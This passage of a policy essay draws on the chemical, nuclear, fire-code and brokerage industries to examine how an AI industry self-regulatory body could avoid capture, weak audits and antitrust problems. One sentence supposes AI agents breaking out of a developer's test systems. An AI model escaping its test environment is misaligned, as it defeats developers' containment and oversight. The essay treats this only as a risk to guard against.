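The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that taking part prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The estimates differ so much that the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both show fewer accidents.

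One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, an AI industry body might do well at preventing model theft, or at stopping agents from breaking out of a developer's test systems. It would be less reliable at preventing misuse by customers, because most of the victims are outside the company.

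### Why outside auditors were not enough

The chemical association, whose members had assessed their own performance, replaced its codes with a new management system in the early 2000s and required outside certification from 2005. Two studies suggest that certification made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

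An auditor who checks that a company has a system for reducing waste may approve the company even if it still releases too much. The White House accord has a similar weakness, because its auditors will check controls that each company designs, and nobody has to punish a company that fails. The evidence from the chemical industry is a reason to expect less from these audits than the signatories do.

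King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which the political scientist Joseph Rees considered highly successful. The institute covered fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

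King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to find a violation and don't gain from hiding it. They based this hypothesis on two industries, but it fits the later certification results, since certifiers were outsiders without a regulator's power to punish. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but it lacks nuclear power's limited competition and regulatory commission, which probably mattered more than the number of companies.

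### How steel companies packed a vote

Open membership can also fail, as a maker of plastic conduit (tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors) found in 1980. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, writes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt with little change. Its members came from industry, labour, universities, insurance, medicine, fire services and government, so it appeared to have much of the breadth that supporters of balance want.

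The code approved steel conduit but not plastic. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. Whichever members attended the annual meeting made the final decision.

Steel producers agreed to bring as many voters as they could, and Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, promised at least 100, according to OpenJurist's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. The steel companies recruited 230 new members, including the wife of an Allied sales director, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people how to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

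If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, everyone else supported plastic conduit by 390 to 164. The steel companies spent a little over $430 a vote to reverse that result. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the companies had got round the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which competitors may lawfully do together. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988; opinion on FindLaw). Allied had obeyed the association's rules, but this did not protect it because the rules failed to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

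Scientists had grounds to worry that burning plastic conduit might release toxic fumes in tall buildings, and the jury accepted that Allied acted partly from a sincere belief that the product was unsafe. The 1984 code allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys. Anyone who looked only for insincere arguments would miss cases like this, where a proposal benefited the steel companies in all buildings but the public only in some.

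An AI standards body could make it much harder to pack a vote with recruits if it let people vote only on proposals that appeared after they joined, and made them disclose who paid their membership fees. It could also require a majority in each category of member. Under that rule, the steel companies' recruits would have swung the industry's vote but not the firefighters'.

The Court refused to treat the association like a legislature partly because no government had given it official authority. An AI company that packed a vote in an authorised body could argue that the body's official authority made its case different, so legislators should state in the authorising statute that victims can still sue.

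### FINRA's treatment of large firms

FINRA has the compulsory membership and penalties that Responsible Care lacked, but critics still accuse it of leniency. Senator Elizabeth Warren says it favours the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Kahn reported that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules.

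Bennett's criticism is the most useful of these for designing an AI body, because he knew the system from the inside and identified a specific fault. A $5 million fine is 5% of annual revenue for a company that earns $100 million, but 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. Penalties based on revenue would reduce large companies' advantage, although a company might still accept the penalty if breaking the rule let it release a model months before its rivals.

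FINRA can label a high-risk brokerage as "restricted" to warn investors, but it gave no firm that label in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, because its clients include law firms that sue brokerages, and one year is a short period to judge by. Its analysis also concerned risky firms in general, so it does not show that FINRA protected the largest ones.

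FINRA's successes are harder to count because there is no similar American brokerage industry without it to compare it with, and nobody sees the frauds that its inspections prevent. But it does expel firms, which the chemical association had not done. SLCG was also able to build its list from public information on customer complaints, regulatory action and brokers' links to expelled firms. Outsiders can use such information to catch a regulator that ignores warning signs, but they could not do this with an AI body that kept all its findings confidential.

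FINRA still faces complaints about leniency even though public governors outnumber industry governors on its board. That majority may have prevented greater leniency. To find out whether FINRA favours large firms, researchers would need to compare its penalties for similar violations at firms of different sizes, because accusations from senators and whistleblowers aren't enough to show it.

### Who pays the regulator, and who chooses it

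Some critics compare industry funding with the credit rating market before 2008, in which bond issuers chose and paid their own rating agencies. The comparison fits auditors that developers choose for themselves, as under the White House accord, better than it fits a single body that every developer must join, because a developer unhappy with that body could not take its fees elsewhere.

Members can still use money to influence a compulsory body if they approve its budget, because they can jointly underfund it. Thomas's charge on suppliers of computing power would help if the statute set the rate. If companies spent $400 billion a year on computing for AI, the body would receive $200 million a year from a 0.05% charge, without having to negotiate with anyone it regulates.

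The charge would create a smaller conflict of interest. If a strict safety rule cut spending on computing by a tenth, the body would lose $20 million a year. A reserve fund, or a rate that rose automatically when spending fell, would largely fix this.

Nguyen and colleagues want standards funded from outside the industry, so they would not accept the charge as a way to pay for them. A fixed-rate charge seems good enough for testing, which costs more than setting standards, while public money could pay for the smaller team that decides what counts as safe.

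The salaries staff hope to earn later may influence them more than the body's present funding does. An evaluator who hopes to work for a laboratory next year has a reason to avoid annoying it. Nguyen and colleagues propose stable careers in evaluation, scholarships in return for service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop the job from becoming a route to a frontier company. The rules would have to be fairly strict to counter the attraction of laboratory salaries.

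### When a safety agreement breaks antitrust law

Companies that agree to delay their products limit what customers can buy, and antitrust law may treat this like any other agreement to restrict output. The issue reached the courts after 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down while safety research caught up. His plan began with independent evaluators working inside each company with much the same access as employees (Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*). He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between competitors.

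Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day, although Altman said companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start work. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

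The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their complaint cites a July statement in which senior laboratory employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They treat the statement as a sign that coordination had begun. The statement is also good evidence that acting alone doesn't work, which is the main argument for a public rule that binds everyone.

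The subscribers will have to prove that a few supportive public statements amounted to an agreement. In November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but the ruling did not decide whether anyone broke the law.

By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). This goes well beyond Amodei's safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. However, Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to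 Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing a Supreme Court case about professional engineers, doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, a company that limited competition could lose in court even with an excellent safety argument.

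There is less disagreement about sharing technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and similar guidance could cover dangerous flaws in AI models. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Guidance also can't stop customers from suing. A compulsory two-month testing period therefore needs a statute, though most exchanges of threat information probably don't.

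### Protection in return for supervision

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) suggests how Congress could limit any antitrust protection it gives industry bodies. Practising dentists controlled a state board that had told people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The Supreme Court held that when active members of a market control a state board, the board is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. State officials must review the substance of the board's decisions, not just have the power to do so, and must be able to veto or change them.

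The dentists' case concerned state governments, so it would apply directly if a state such as California created an AI board. Congress would have to write its own protection for a federal body, and could borrow the same condition. Under that condition, a developer would be safe from antitrust claims for following a rule that the supervising agency had reviewed and approved. The protection would not cover private agreements about release dates, prices or customers, even if the companies reached them at the body's meetings.

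On these terms, SAFA would get no special protection, because its founders plan to launch it without government oversight. If cloud companies or insurers began to demand compliance with a SAFA standard, a developer that the standard unfairly excluded might be able to sue SAFA's members, much as Indian Head sued Allied. That risk gives the founders a reason to let competitors take part.

### Looking for favouritism in an AI body's records

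The chemical and nuclear records support penalties backed by a government agency more clearly than they support the other possible safeguards. Supervision and sanctions probably work best together, because an agency that can't punish companies resembles the chemical certifiers, and an unsupervised industry body may punish its weakest members first. The evidence for an independent majority is weaker. There are good reasons for outside funding, but none of these industries provides a clean test of it.

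An AI body would produce its own evidence if the law made it keep and publish the right records.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Independent majority | Independent governors sometimes pass a costly rule over the industry's objections | They never do, even when technical staff recommend it |
| Sanctions | Companies stop repeating a violation after a penalty | Large companies pay and carry on |
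| Outside funding | Tests stay equally strict when budgets or paymasters change | Evaluators who fail models lose work |
| Supervision | The agency rewrites rules that burden small developers without making models safer | Outside reviewers find such rules after the agency has approved them |

Enforcement figures could reveal favouritism fairly quickly. For example, a body might penalise 10 of the 40 serious violations it finds at its three largest members (25%), but 15 of the 20 it finds at smaller members (75%). The large companies' violations might have been less dangerous, so the supervising agency should have independent experts compare the files with the names removed. Evaluators could do something similar for some tests, with two teams assessing the same model and only one knowing who made it. If that team regularly gave famous laboratories better results than the other team did, the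 body would have a bias problem that membership counts could not reveal.

Researchers would also need figures from before the body existed. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because the law had required plants to report toxic emissions since 1987, about two years before the programme began. Even with thousands of plants, their result depended on the method they used. A dozen AI developers will give much weaker statistics, so researchers should count individual models and incidents as well as companies. Congress could require developers to start reporting their models and incidents at least a year before it authorises any industry body. The requirement could also cover companies just below the membership threshold, so that researchers could compare their models with those of members.
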